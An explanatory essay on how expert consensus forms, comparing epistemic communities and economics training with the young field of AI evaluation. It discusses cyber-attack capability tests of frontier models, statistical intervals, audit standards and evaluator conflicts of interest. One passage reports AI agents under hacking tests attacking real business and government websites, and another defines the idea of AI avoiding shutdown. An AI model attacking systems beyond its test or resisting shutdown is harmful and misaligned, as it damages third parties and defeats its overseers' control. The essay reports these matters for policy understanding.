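# How professional consensus forms, and whether AI evaluation and safety standards can reach it

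## What AI evaluators do and what experts can agree on

AI evaluation means testing an AI model or system to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that develop AI models test them before release. Third-party evaluators, meaning people or organisations outside the developer, also test models or check the developer's safety claims, and several governments run AI safety institutes that do similar work. The results help a company decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. The field is small, but demand for its work is growing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. In late September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that commits them to work with an independent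 external auditor or evaluator, although no recognised scheme yet certifies who is competent to do this work.

Members of older fields with recognised expertise train in similar ways, accept the same methods and staff the bodies that write the rules, so two of them will often give an outsider the same answer to a question. AI evaluators are not yet in that position, and a single test is enough to show where they might and might not agree.

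In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, on The Last Ones, a simulated attack against a corporate network. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the simulation has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take people about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

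Experts could agree about the finding (what the model can do), the method (how many attempts it gets, with what tools and what budget) and the acceptable risk (what result should stop a release). Those who agree on one may still disagree on the others.

### How much ten attempts can tell

Three in ten is a count of what happened. The finding that matters is the rate at which the model would succeed if the institute repeated the test indefinitely, and ten attempts pin that rate down only loosely. One way to express the looseness is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Call the true rate θ. The interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 0.3, with the standard error calculated from θ itself:

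|0.3 − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/10)

The two ends are 0.108 and 0.603. At the usual 95% level, then, the result is compatible with a model that finishes the attack about one time in nine, and also with one that finishes it three times in five. (The 95% means that intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.)

The comparison between models is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and finished none, which gives an interval of 0% to 28% for its success rate. If the two models were equally able and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by chance. The average step counts are more informative, because each attempt contributes a number from 0 to 32 instead of a yes or a no.

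Even this arithmetic depends on agreeing which formula to use. The one in many introductory textbooks puts the observed 0.3 in place of θ under the root. It gives 2% to 58% for Mythos Preview and an interval of zero width for Opus 4.6, which wrongly implies that ten failures make an eleventh certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found such intervals too narrow. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favour Wilson's interval, which contained the true rate 95.6% of the time with 15 observations, compared with 72.2% for the common t interval. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 7% to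 65% for 3 in 10, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary.

Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the Wilson interval to between 22% and 40%, but that many attempts could use ten billion tokens. They would also reduce the uncertainty about only this one network. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. The AI Security Institute therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker already has access to, and says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

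### Method and acceptable risk

Small choices of method, such as which version of a model is tested and how many tokens it may use, can change the score a lot. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, with a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models far more tokens than testers usually allow and found that scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including ones in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss part of the progress between generations.

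Testers also count successes differently. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the scoring rules for about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The UK institute averages over single attempts. OpenAI, on its own simulated networks, records a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. Under that rule, a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent try has a 99.7% chance of passing (1 − 0.7¹⁶). The same ability would appear as 30% in one report and as a near-certain pass in the other, though neither report would be wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

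Whether a risk is acceptable is a separate question from what an evaluation finds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in April. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Some sceptics concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating. Part of the disagreement was about the finding itself. As Epoch AI points out, some of the comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the version that Anthropic's partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known weaknesses into working attacks.

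Better measurement could settle that part, but two companies that accepted the same results might still disagree about when to hold a model back. That decision also depends on how much damage an attacker could do, how quickly other firms repair their systems, and what defenders lose if they cannot use the model. An expert in network attacks can inform the decision but has no special authority to make it. The UK institute's April report follows its results with advice on security updates and access controls, but does not name a score at which a developer should hold a model back.

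### Tests, audits and certificates

People in the field use several words for checks of this kind, and not always alike. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count the study of an AI company, as well as of its models, as evaluation. The guidance for third-party evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union, deals with tests of models and mostly with tests of capability. The main terms are these:

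| Term | Meaning | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models | Universities, companies, nonprofits and government institutes build them |
| Capability test | A measurement of how well a model performs certain tasks | Developers, third-party evaluators, AI safety institutes |
| Safeguard test | An attempt to defeat the protections around a model | Developers, third-party evaluators, AI safety institutes |
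| Audit | A systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard | Qualified auditors, in the strict sense from outside the company |
| Standard | A published document that sets agreed requirements or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | Standards bodies, with experts from industry, government and universities |
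| Certification | A formal statement that a person, product or organisation meets set requirements | Certification bodies |
| Accreditation | A formal statement that a certifying or testing body is itself competent | Accreditation bodies |

The 32-step attack is a capability test. A safeguard test of the same model would check whether a stranger could talk it into such an attack after Anthropic had trained it to refuse. An auditor would also examine whether the company restricted access as it said it had, whether thieves could copy the model, and how managers decided to release it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information for this purpose because, they argue, a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it.

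A laboratory might certify that a kettle meets an electrical safety standard, while an accreditation body examines the laboratory itself, including its staff, instruments and procedures. The buyer can then rely on the certification mark without knowing anything about the laboratory or the accreditation body.

AI evaluation has few of these upper layers, though it does have some voluntary standards. One of them, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators and says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed under AEF-1 that it had received four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. The standard brought the shortfall to light but did not oblige OpenAI to allow more time.

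### What counts as consensus

A field has a consensus on a question when nearly everyone competent to judge it accepts the same answer, has examined the reasons for it, and could have objected without harming their career. A majority is weaker than a consensus. If 60% of evaluators thought three completions in ten should stop a release, a vote would produce a decision, but an outsider would mainly learn that the experts disagree.

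Experts may also adopt a convention because they need a common rule and it matters less which one they choose. Examples include the 95% level for intervals and the UK AI Security Institute's limit of 2.5 million tokens on a set of shorter cyber tasks. The institute says the limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. Evaluators can follow such a rule without believing that it measures a model's full ability, but later readers may mistake the capped score for that ability.

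Agreement that comes from shared employers, funders or offices is harder to detect. The nonprofit METR, one of the best-known evaluators, disclosed in one report that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. It also said that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies because it uses their products for free and works with unreleased models. METR says that it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies and decides its own research methods. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

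He is likely right. A shared background does not make a view false, but it does make agreement weaker evidence. Ten evaluators who learned a method from the same colleague provide less evidence for it than ten who arrived at it separately. Long lists of names need the same caution. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, but it states on its first page that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, and some of them work for organisations that would gain business if audits became common. Agreement among people with opposed interests is better evidence, because each has a different reason to look for faults. An example would be Anthropic, a rival company and a government institute all accepting the same estimate of what Mythos Preview can do.

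Not every question needs a full consensus. A convention is often enough to set a token budget, as long as everyone remembers that it is a convention, and a legislature may properly decide by majority vote how much risk is acceptable. But a vote cannot determine the rate at which a model can take over a network, and outsiders have to rely on people who know how to measure it.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) look at how older fields reached agreement. Early thermometers gave different readings, and reconciling them showed which liquids made reliable instruments and led to a better understanding of temperature. The car industry at first blamed drivers for accidents. Attention later turned to the design of the car and, in Europe, to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, so the meaning of a "safe" car changed along with the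 tests. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation needs measures that track real-world performance, repeated refinement of those measures, and institutions to sustain the work.

People disagree about who should build those institutions and when. Some want to professionalise AI evaluation soon. Others think it is too early to standardise methods that may be out of date within a year, or fear that one school of thought, or the AI companies, will define the field. Older fields reached agreement through expert networks that advised governments, university disciplines, professions that controlled entry to the work, and standards bodies. In some cases the experts agreed and were wrong. The question is which of these routes led to agreement that deserved trust, and which are open to AI evaluation.

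## Expert networks that advise governments, and whether AI safety has one

When officials face a problem they do not understand, they ask experts. Sometimes those experts already know one another and agree, and the same network advises several governments at once. Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in some field and can claim with authority to know what policymakers need to know. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

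- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what different policies would do about it;
- tests of validity, meaning criteria by which they decide among themselves whether a claim is sound;
- a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

The tests of validity only have to satisfy the members, so a group can meet Haas's definition and still be wrong. Haas doubted that outsiders could usually evaluate the tests, and he wanted to explain how much influence experts have on policy, whether or not their advice is correct.

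Shared values and shared causal beliefs together distinguish an epistemic community from other groups that try to influence policy:

| Group | Same values? | Same account of causes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Whale scientists who advised on the management of whaling |
| Discipline or profession | Not necessarily | Largely | Economists as a whole |
| Interest group | Yes, often with a material interest | Not necessarily | Managers in the whaling industry |
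| Advocacy network | Yes | Not necessarily | Environmentalists who lobbied over whaling |

Economists as a whole are not an expert network of this kind, because they have different goals. A subgroup such as the Keynesians may be one, because its members share a policy programme as well as their training.

Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their account of the causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. One of his examples is the dispute over the ozone layer, in which atmospheric scientists who worked for industry kept to their scientific views even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

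### From uncertainty to routine

Haas's explanation of how such a network gains influence begins with uncertainty. Officials may have plenty of data and still not know how a process works or what a policy would do, especially if the result also depends on other countries. They do not always notice how little they understand, and often look for help only after a crisis or a failed policy. In a crisis, leaders also can no longer tell which allies or strategy would keep them in power, and the usual procedures may stop working.

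The experts then explain what causes the problem, who stands to win or lose, and which options cannot work. This can change what a government believes is in its interest. For example, a government that regarded missile defence as pure protection might come to see it as a reason for its rival to build more missiles.

Members of the network also sit on government advisory committees, join regulatory agencies and work in the secretariats of international organisations, where they can write their view into rules. Such posts have become more common because government has grown. Haas notes that 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982.

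Eventually officials routinely follow the rules without having met the experts behind them, and governments in other countries adopt the same ideas. Cooperation can then continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

Agreement among experts does not always lead governments to cooperate. On international commodity agreements, the experts concluded that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

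### The Mediterranean and the missile treaty

Haas's clearest example was pollution control in the Mediterranean. In 1975 most of the countries around the sea adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, which the UN Environment Programme sponsored, and in 1980 they agreed to control pollution from land as well. In a 1989 study, Haas argued that the plan strengthened the position of a group of ecologists, who then steered their governments towards stricter and broader rules.

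According to Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011), a review of two decades of research, the ecologists persuaded officials in several countries to accept new environmental standards and a common understanding of the problem. Governments then adopted policies they would not otherwise have chosen. Other natural scientists sided with the ecologists on some questions without sharing all their values. Dunlop considers the case extreme. She argues that most expert groups influence only some of what officials believe about an issue, and mostly while officials are still working out what the problem is.

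*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) studies a network that began in a single country. American arms-control experts had to advise on a kind of war that no two nuclear powers had fought. Since leaders had no experience to go by, their expectations came largely from the experts' theories and models. One theory was that a defence against missiles could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to overcome the other's defence. The US government chose the experts' ideas as the basis for its negotiations, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

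Adler's experts belonged to several factions that had common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. An epistemic community can evidently have a large effect without agreeing on everything.

The two cases differ in how well anyone could check the experts' claims. Ecologists could measure pollution in seawater and see whether it fell. The arms-control experts could point to the absence of nuclear war, but so could people with different theories of what was preventing it. Their consensus shaped a major treaty, although nobody could test their central claim directly. Much of the advice governments now receive about catastrophic risks from AI is similarly hard to test.

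### Who chooses the experts

A government that can choose its experts may pick those who already agree with it. Dunlop distinguishes communities that form independently among researchers from those that decision-makers assemble to justify a policy they have already chosen. The Delors Committee, for example, worked out the technical means for a European monetary union that its sponsors already wanted. Haas wrote that officials sometimes seek advice to legitimise a decision, and that they can share the blame with the experts if it goes badly. He added that these experts may still move the policy in a direction the officials had not planned.

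Governments can also find rival experts. In Dunlop's research on growth hormones for livestock, expert communities in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its experts to justify its own policy. In South Africa, a group that Jeremy Youde calls a "counter-epistemic community" wrongly rejected the accepted account of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. President Thabo Mbeki's government gave such views a hearing.

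The influence of experts is also hard to separate from the power of the governments that listen to them. The United States was one of two superpowers when it adopted the arms-control ideas, so the 1972 treaty may owe as much to American power as to the ideas. Haas accepts that the distribution of power strongly affects whether states do what experts prefer. He looks for the experts' influence by comparing a country's policy before and after they became active, and countries that had such experts with countries that did not. These comparisons help, but a government that brings ecologists into its ministries may already have been inclined to clean up its coast.

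Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collects these and other criticisms. Ronald Krebs accepts that experts may guide decisions on technical matters such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic questions of international politics from them. He also asks whether the experts may be pursuing their own careers or reflecting their own country's interests. James Sebenius and Dunlop argue that experts have to bargain and build coalitions like everyone else in politics.

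Cross replies by broadening Haas's model. She argues that uncertainty is the normal state of international affairs, so experts are at work all the time and not only after a crisis. In her view, diplomats, judges and military officers can form epistemic communities just as scientists can, and government employees can belong to them too. A group can qualify no matter who first brought it together, as long as its members go on to develop professional ties and shared aims beyond their official task. She points out that the US government initially selected Adler's arms-control experts.

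This reply justifies the label better than it addresses the worry behind it. If a government chose a committee's members from one of several schools of thought, their agreement partly reflects the government's choice, even though the committee may well come to act independently.

Cross also proposes that epistemic communities can be stronger or weaker. She expects a community to have more influence if its members have gone through demanding selection and similar training, meet often and informally, and share professional norms and a common culture. One of her examples is the senior military officers who represent their countries in the European Union. If instructions from home would force them to oppose an existing consensus, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

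Cross's hypothesis about influence is plausible, but it is less helpful to an outsider deciding whether to trust the experts. In her example, the consensus survives even though nobody in the opposing capital has changed their mind. Shared training and informal contact may make a group more persuasive, but they also make its agreement weaker evidence that it is right.

### The case that AI safety has such a community

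The term "epistemic community" needs some care when applied to AI. Dunlop found 638 publications across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's essay, but few of them check whether a group shares the four elements of his definition. More often they use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give policy advice.

In this debate, AI safety means research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Ahmed and co-authors argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that the field already has an epistemic community. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good; from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and from the study of risks to human survival.

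They analysed four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In the typical route into the field that they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (a book on the dangers of advanced AI), and follows the forums. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and learns from the same forums how to make the models safer.

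Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, made large grants to people and organisations in this network. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued, and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to it for advice. This resembles the step in Haas's account where uncertain officials seek experts to interpret a problem for them.

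Ahmed and co-authors use a looser definition of an epistemic community than Haas, however. They require clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, but not a common account of causes or a common policy aim. Forums, career advice and prizes are also ordinary ways to build a young field, and a sceptic could find something similar in many others. The analysis is good evidence of how newcomers learn a common outlook, but finding out how many experts hold that outlook takes a survey.

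### What AI experts believe about severe risk

The available surveys show a wide spread of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave it a lower chance.

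For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts the reasons for their views. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that may escape control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the 111 were a random sample of AI experts, the Wilson interval for that figure would be 69% to 85%, still a clear majority. However, people who choose to answer such a survey may not be typical.

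Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain AI safety terms better. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about it. The survey cannot show whether sceptics would change their minds if they learned the terms.

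An epistemic community can exist inside a divided discipline, as Keynesians did within economics. But the surveys show that the AI safety community cannot speak for AI researchers in general on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Researchers who start from present harms

Other researchers start from the harms that AI systems already cause and the places where people use them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take this approach to independent verification organisations, which are licensed or designated outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They argue that most plans for such bodies concentrate on catastrophic risk and on the companies that build the most capable models, and so neglect less extreme but far more common harms.

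They differ from many AI safety researchers on what makes a system risky. They argue that the risk depends on the system's configuration, its users and the institution around it, and that testers cannot infer it from the model alone. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, but perhaps only the screening would need an outside check. They also want different people to do the testing. For accessibility, one of them has proposed teams that include people with disabilities and trials in homes, workplaces and public spaces.

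The two outlooks can lead to opposite decisions about where to spend a limited budget. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill on AI risk. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon that could kill 50 or more people or cause a billion dollars of damage. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

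Someone worried about catastrophe could reply that common harms leave evidence, so courts and existing regulators can deal with them as they appear, whereas society may not recover from a large enough disaster. Kalkar and colleagues could answer that often nobody collects the evidence. In Michigan, the state auditor could not get complete and timely data about an algorithm that the unemployment agency used, because the agency depended on an outside developer for the data. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about how much weight to give a small chance of a very large loss.

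### A common aim and missing tests

People on different sides of these divisions support outside evaluation. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

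This agreement is stronger on who should check AI systems than on what the checkers should look for. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risk, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require such assessments every six months. Connecticut has instead set up a pilot in which up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems against the state's own standards of risk and harm.

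The Illinois law and the federal bill frame the problem as the AI safety community does, but we can't tell from their wording whether experts or companies persuaded the lawmakers. The companies that build the most capable models had their own reasons to favour this framing. OpenAI backs the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), and proposals from industry mostly target catastrophic risk.

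In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites. Haas expected shocks like this to send officials to experts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators and auditors in September. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies, so in Haas's terms, the experts were beginning to take up posts.

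Experts agree least on how to tell whether an evaluation is valid. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results about how a model behaves outside the settings in which researchers test it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI. There are more sources of variation when a model is part of a larger system, and more still when several agents work together.

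Mallen and Reuel agree that current tests are limited, which is useful for officials to know but does not tell them what a good test would look like. AI researchers also lack the kind of common evidence that the Mediterranean ecologists had in their measurements of the water. An evaluator who has seen a model break into a simulated network and a researcher who has collected complaints from rejected job applicants can each doubt that the other's evidence settles whether an AI system is safe.

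### The warning of a monoculture

Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warned in 2026 that AI evaluators may be too much alike. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of their argument, many current evaluators have "much cultural or social entanglement" with employees of the companies whose models they test. The two groups share professional and social networks and hold similar views about the nature of AI risks. This could create an ideological "monoculture" in which evaluators do not question one another's methods and findings hard enough.

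This goes beyond a financial conflict of interest. An evaluator could turn down every payment from AI companies and still look only for the dangers that friends and former colleagues find plausible. Members of a close group may also fail to notice that nobody has looked elsewhere. Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy organisation, has raised a related worry. In a paper she co-wrote in September, she noted that proposals centred on catastrophe may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast.

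The warning rests mainly on observations about a small field, and it does not measure how often shared views have led evaluators to miss something. The critics also belong to the networks they describe. Bogen once led work on responsible AI at Meta, and all four people who wrote the paper reporting her warning belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which has its own interest in what counts as good evaluation. Experience inside a company can also help an evaluator know where problems are likely to be.

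Still, the argument is serious, because the ties that worry Bogen and her co-authors resemble those that Cross expects to make an expert community influential. If Cross is right, the most closely knit group of evaluators will tend to have the most influence on officials, whether or not anyone has tested its views against strong opposition.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators should not also decide which risks deserve regulation. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need an outside check, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, and evaluators would apply them. They also want evaluators to be neutral, in the sense that evaluators can have opinions about AI but should not let those opinions determine their findings. They point out that forensic scientists had to introduce safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect them from bias.

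### One community or several

The group that Ahmed and co-authors describe comes closest to Haas's definition. It consists of researchers, funders and policy specialists who put catastrophic risk first. They share values and want governments to act against that risk, and most of them accept a similar account of how advanced AI could get out of control. They also share some habits for judging claims, such as forecasting, but have not yet agreed on how to tell whether a test result predicts what a model will do in the world.

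Researchers who start from AI's present harms have their own account of what causes those harms and their own policy aim, and they disagree with the first group about which evidence matters most. They seem to be forming a second, looser community that draws on civil rights work, disability advocacy and the study of institutions as well as computer science.

Evaluators share an occupation, but they do not form a third community. Some belong to one of these two, some work for governments or companies, and some may have no strong view about catastrophe. Their common support for independent testing is closer to the alliance of factions that Adler found among arms-control experts. The 1972 treaty shows that such an alliance can change policy. But a government that staffs its new advisory bodies from only one of the two communities will hear more agreement about AI risk than exists among the people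 who study it.

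## Economics and the IMF as a model of shared training

Members of an expert network may come from several disciplines and have to work out what they agree on. A university discipline can build agreement earlier, by teaching students a common method before they take a job. A discipline that does this for a whole field forms the field's academic core. It sets the curriculum, ranks people's work through journals and hiring, and supplies employers with graduates who already agree on what makes a good argument.

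Economics is the fullest example of shared training. Economists run finance ministries and central banks in many countries, and they dominate the professional staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to its loans. Several researchers have examined how the policies these economists supported relate to where they had studied or worked, which gives some idea of how much shared training matters. The 2008 financial crisis also showed what well-trained economists can overlook as a group.

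### How economists come to agree on method

American economics departments teach their doctoral students much the same material. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2014) cites a 1990 survey that found graduate education "amazingly similar" across programmes. Economists also rely on textbooks more than other social scientists do, and professors at the leading departments tend to write the graduate textbooks.

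Hiring reinforces this. When Fourcade and colleagues wrote, most economics departments ranked their own graduating students, and a placement officer promoted them to employers. Universities, government agencies, international institutions and companies interviewed the candidates in hotel suites at a large annual conference. Sociologists would have found a collective ranking unworkable and objectionable. Ranking worked in economics because a department in California and an agency in Washington roughly agreed on what made a candidate strong.

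The leading departments also have an unusual hold on the discipline's journals and its professional association:

| Measure (United States) | Economics | Sociology | Political science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that stay within the discipline, 1997 | 81% | 52% | 59% |
| Elected leaders of the national association who work in a top-five department, 2010–2014 | 72% | 20% | 12% |
| Authors in a leading journal who have a doctorate from a top-five department | 45% and 58% (two journals) | 35% (one journal) | No figure |

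Economists may agree about quality, with the best work coming from a few places, or those few places may decide what counts as quality. Fourcade and colleagues think that consensus and control can strengthen each other. The evidence for some control is fairly good. Between 2003 and 2012, Harvard graduates made up 20.5% of authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which Harvard edits, but only about 10% or 11% in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which Chicago edits. Part of the gap may come from who submits papers where. But Chicago's sociologists also edit a leading journal, and they show no such preference for their own colleagues.

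Professors' control over students makes agreement between them weaker evidence for an outsider, because students whose professors are about to rank them have a reason to keep quiet about any disagreement.

Economists also pay little attention to neighbouring fields. In the 2000s, 0.3% of citations in the *American Economic Review* went to the top 25 sociology journals, while 2.3% of citations in the *American Sociological Review* went to the top economics journals. In a 2006 survey, 57% of the economists who replied disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline. Most respondents in each of the five other fields agreed. Only about 44 economists replied, so the share of all economists who disagreed could easily be below half.

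A discipline with a strong core can evidently change its tests of good work without losing its authority. For decades after the Second World War, ambitious economists proved their worth with mathematical theory. In the 1990s and 2000s, the emphasis moved to careful research design and to experiments that could show cause and effect. The same departments stayed on top throughout. However, the people who lead a discipline may decide when its tests change.

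### American standards and Mexican policy

In a 2006 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Marion Fourcade described how economics became a global profession. Economists claimed that their theories held everywhere, governments found economics useful for running a modern state, and economists in different countries were connected mainly through the United States. She and her co-authors later wrote that scholars outside the US are much more likely to define themselves by recognition from American institutions than the other way round.

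*Managing Mexico* (Babb, 2002) follows the process in one country. Babb read more than 250 undergraduate theses from two rival economics programmes and coded which theorists the students cited, what methods they used and what they thought of government intervention. She used theses because she could not find collections of old course syllabuses, which she had hoped to compare.

Government officials founded Mexico's first economics programme in 1929, at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), to train people for the state bureaucracy. Its teaching was nationalist and often socialist. Business groups that disliked government policy set up a competitor in 1946, later called ITAM. ITAM remained an obscure night school until it adopted an American-style economics curriculum between the mid-1960s and early 1970s. It then became one of the main sources of senior officials, many of whom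 went on to doctorates in the United States. Under three presidents in a row, economists trained at Harvard, Yale, MIT and Chicago led reforms that sold state industries, protected the property of foreign investors and removed trade barriers.

Babb thinks Mexico's need for foreign money explains its turn to free-market economics better than what the students learned abroad does. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt. It needed help from the IMF, the US Treasury and foreign investors, so it promoted people they trusted. An MIT doctorate was useful partly for what its holder knew and partly because the person negotiating for the other side might have one too.

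Babb distinguishes two reasons governments come to resemble one another. Under what she calls coercive isomorphism, a government conforms because it depends on outside money. Under expert isomorphism, professionals inside the government reshape it according to their training. She finds both in Mexico, but concludes that the experts gained power because the government needed money.

UNAM's history supports Babb's argument that a profession can do without wide public belief in its expertise as long as some group is willing to pay for that expertise. UNAM's economists also had a common outlook, but as their programme moved further left, it lost the support of the state, their main employer. Their shared training did not bring them influence once nobody with resources wanted what they knew.

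Policy can even come before the theory that justifies it. Latin American governments turned to protecting their industries after 1929, when export prices and foreign investment collapsed. The United Nations commission whose economists supplied the theoretical case for this policy only began work in 1948.

Training still made some difference in Mexico. Senior officials preferred subordinates like themselves, often their former students, so their outlook could outlast the crisis that first gave it power. Babb also cites a comparison of fifteen countries that found US-trained economists had played a prominent part in promoting market reforms in eight of them.

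### Training and the freeing of capital flows

Capital controls restrict how much money people can move into or out of a country. The IMF's founding articles allow governments to keep them, but by the 1990s its staff were encouraging many countries to remove them. *Testing and measuring the role of ideas* (Chwieroth, 2007) investigates how far the staff's own beliefs explained the change.

In his research on capital flows, Chwieroth used each person's organisational background as a stand-in for their beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Ban and Patenaude (2019), in *The Professional Politics of the Austerity Debate*, explain that he used publications in the *American Economic Review* to identify 14 departments whose research was likely to be closest to economic orthodoxy. They included Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley, Wisconsin and the Hebrew University. According to their summary,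 Chwieroth showed that the IMF's support for freer capital flows coincided with a shift towards New Classical economics in the US departments from which it recruited. New Classical economics puts more trust in markets and less in governments' ability to steer the economy.

The method allows researchers to compare hundreds of people whom nobody could interview, but a department is a rough guide to what its graduates believe. MIT is not on the list, although Mexico's finance minister Pedro Aspe, one of the best-known free-market reformers, earned his doctorate there. Other factors could also explain the timing. International financial markets were growing in the same years, and powerful governments had their own reasons to want them open.

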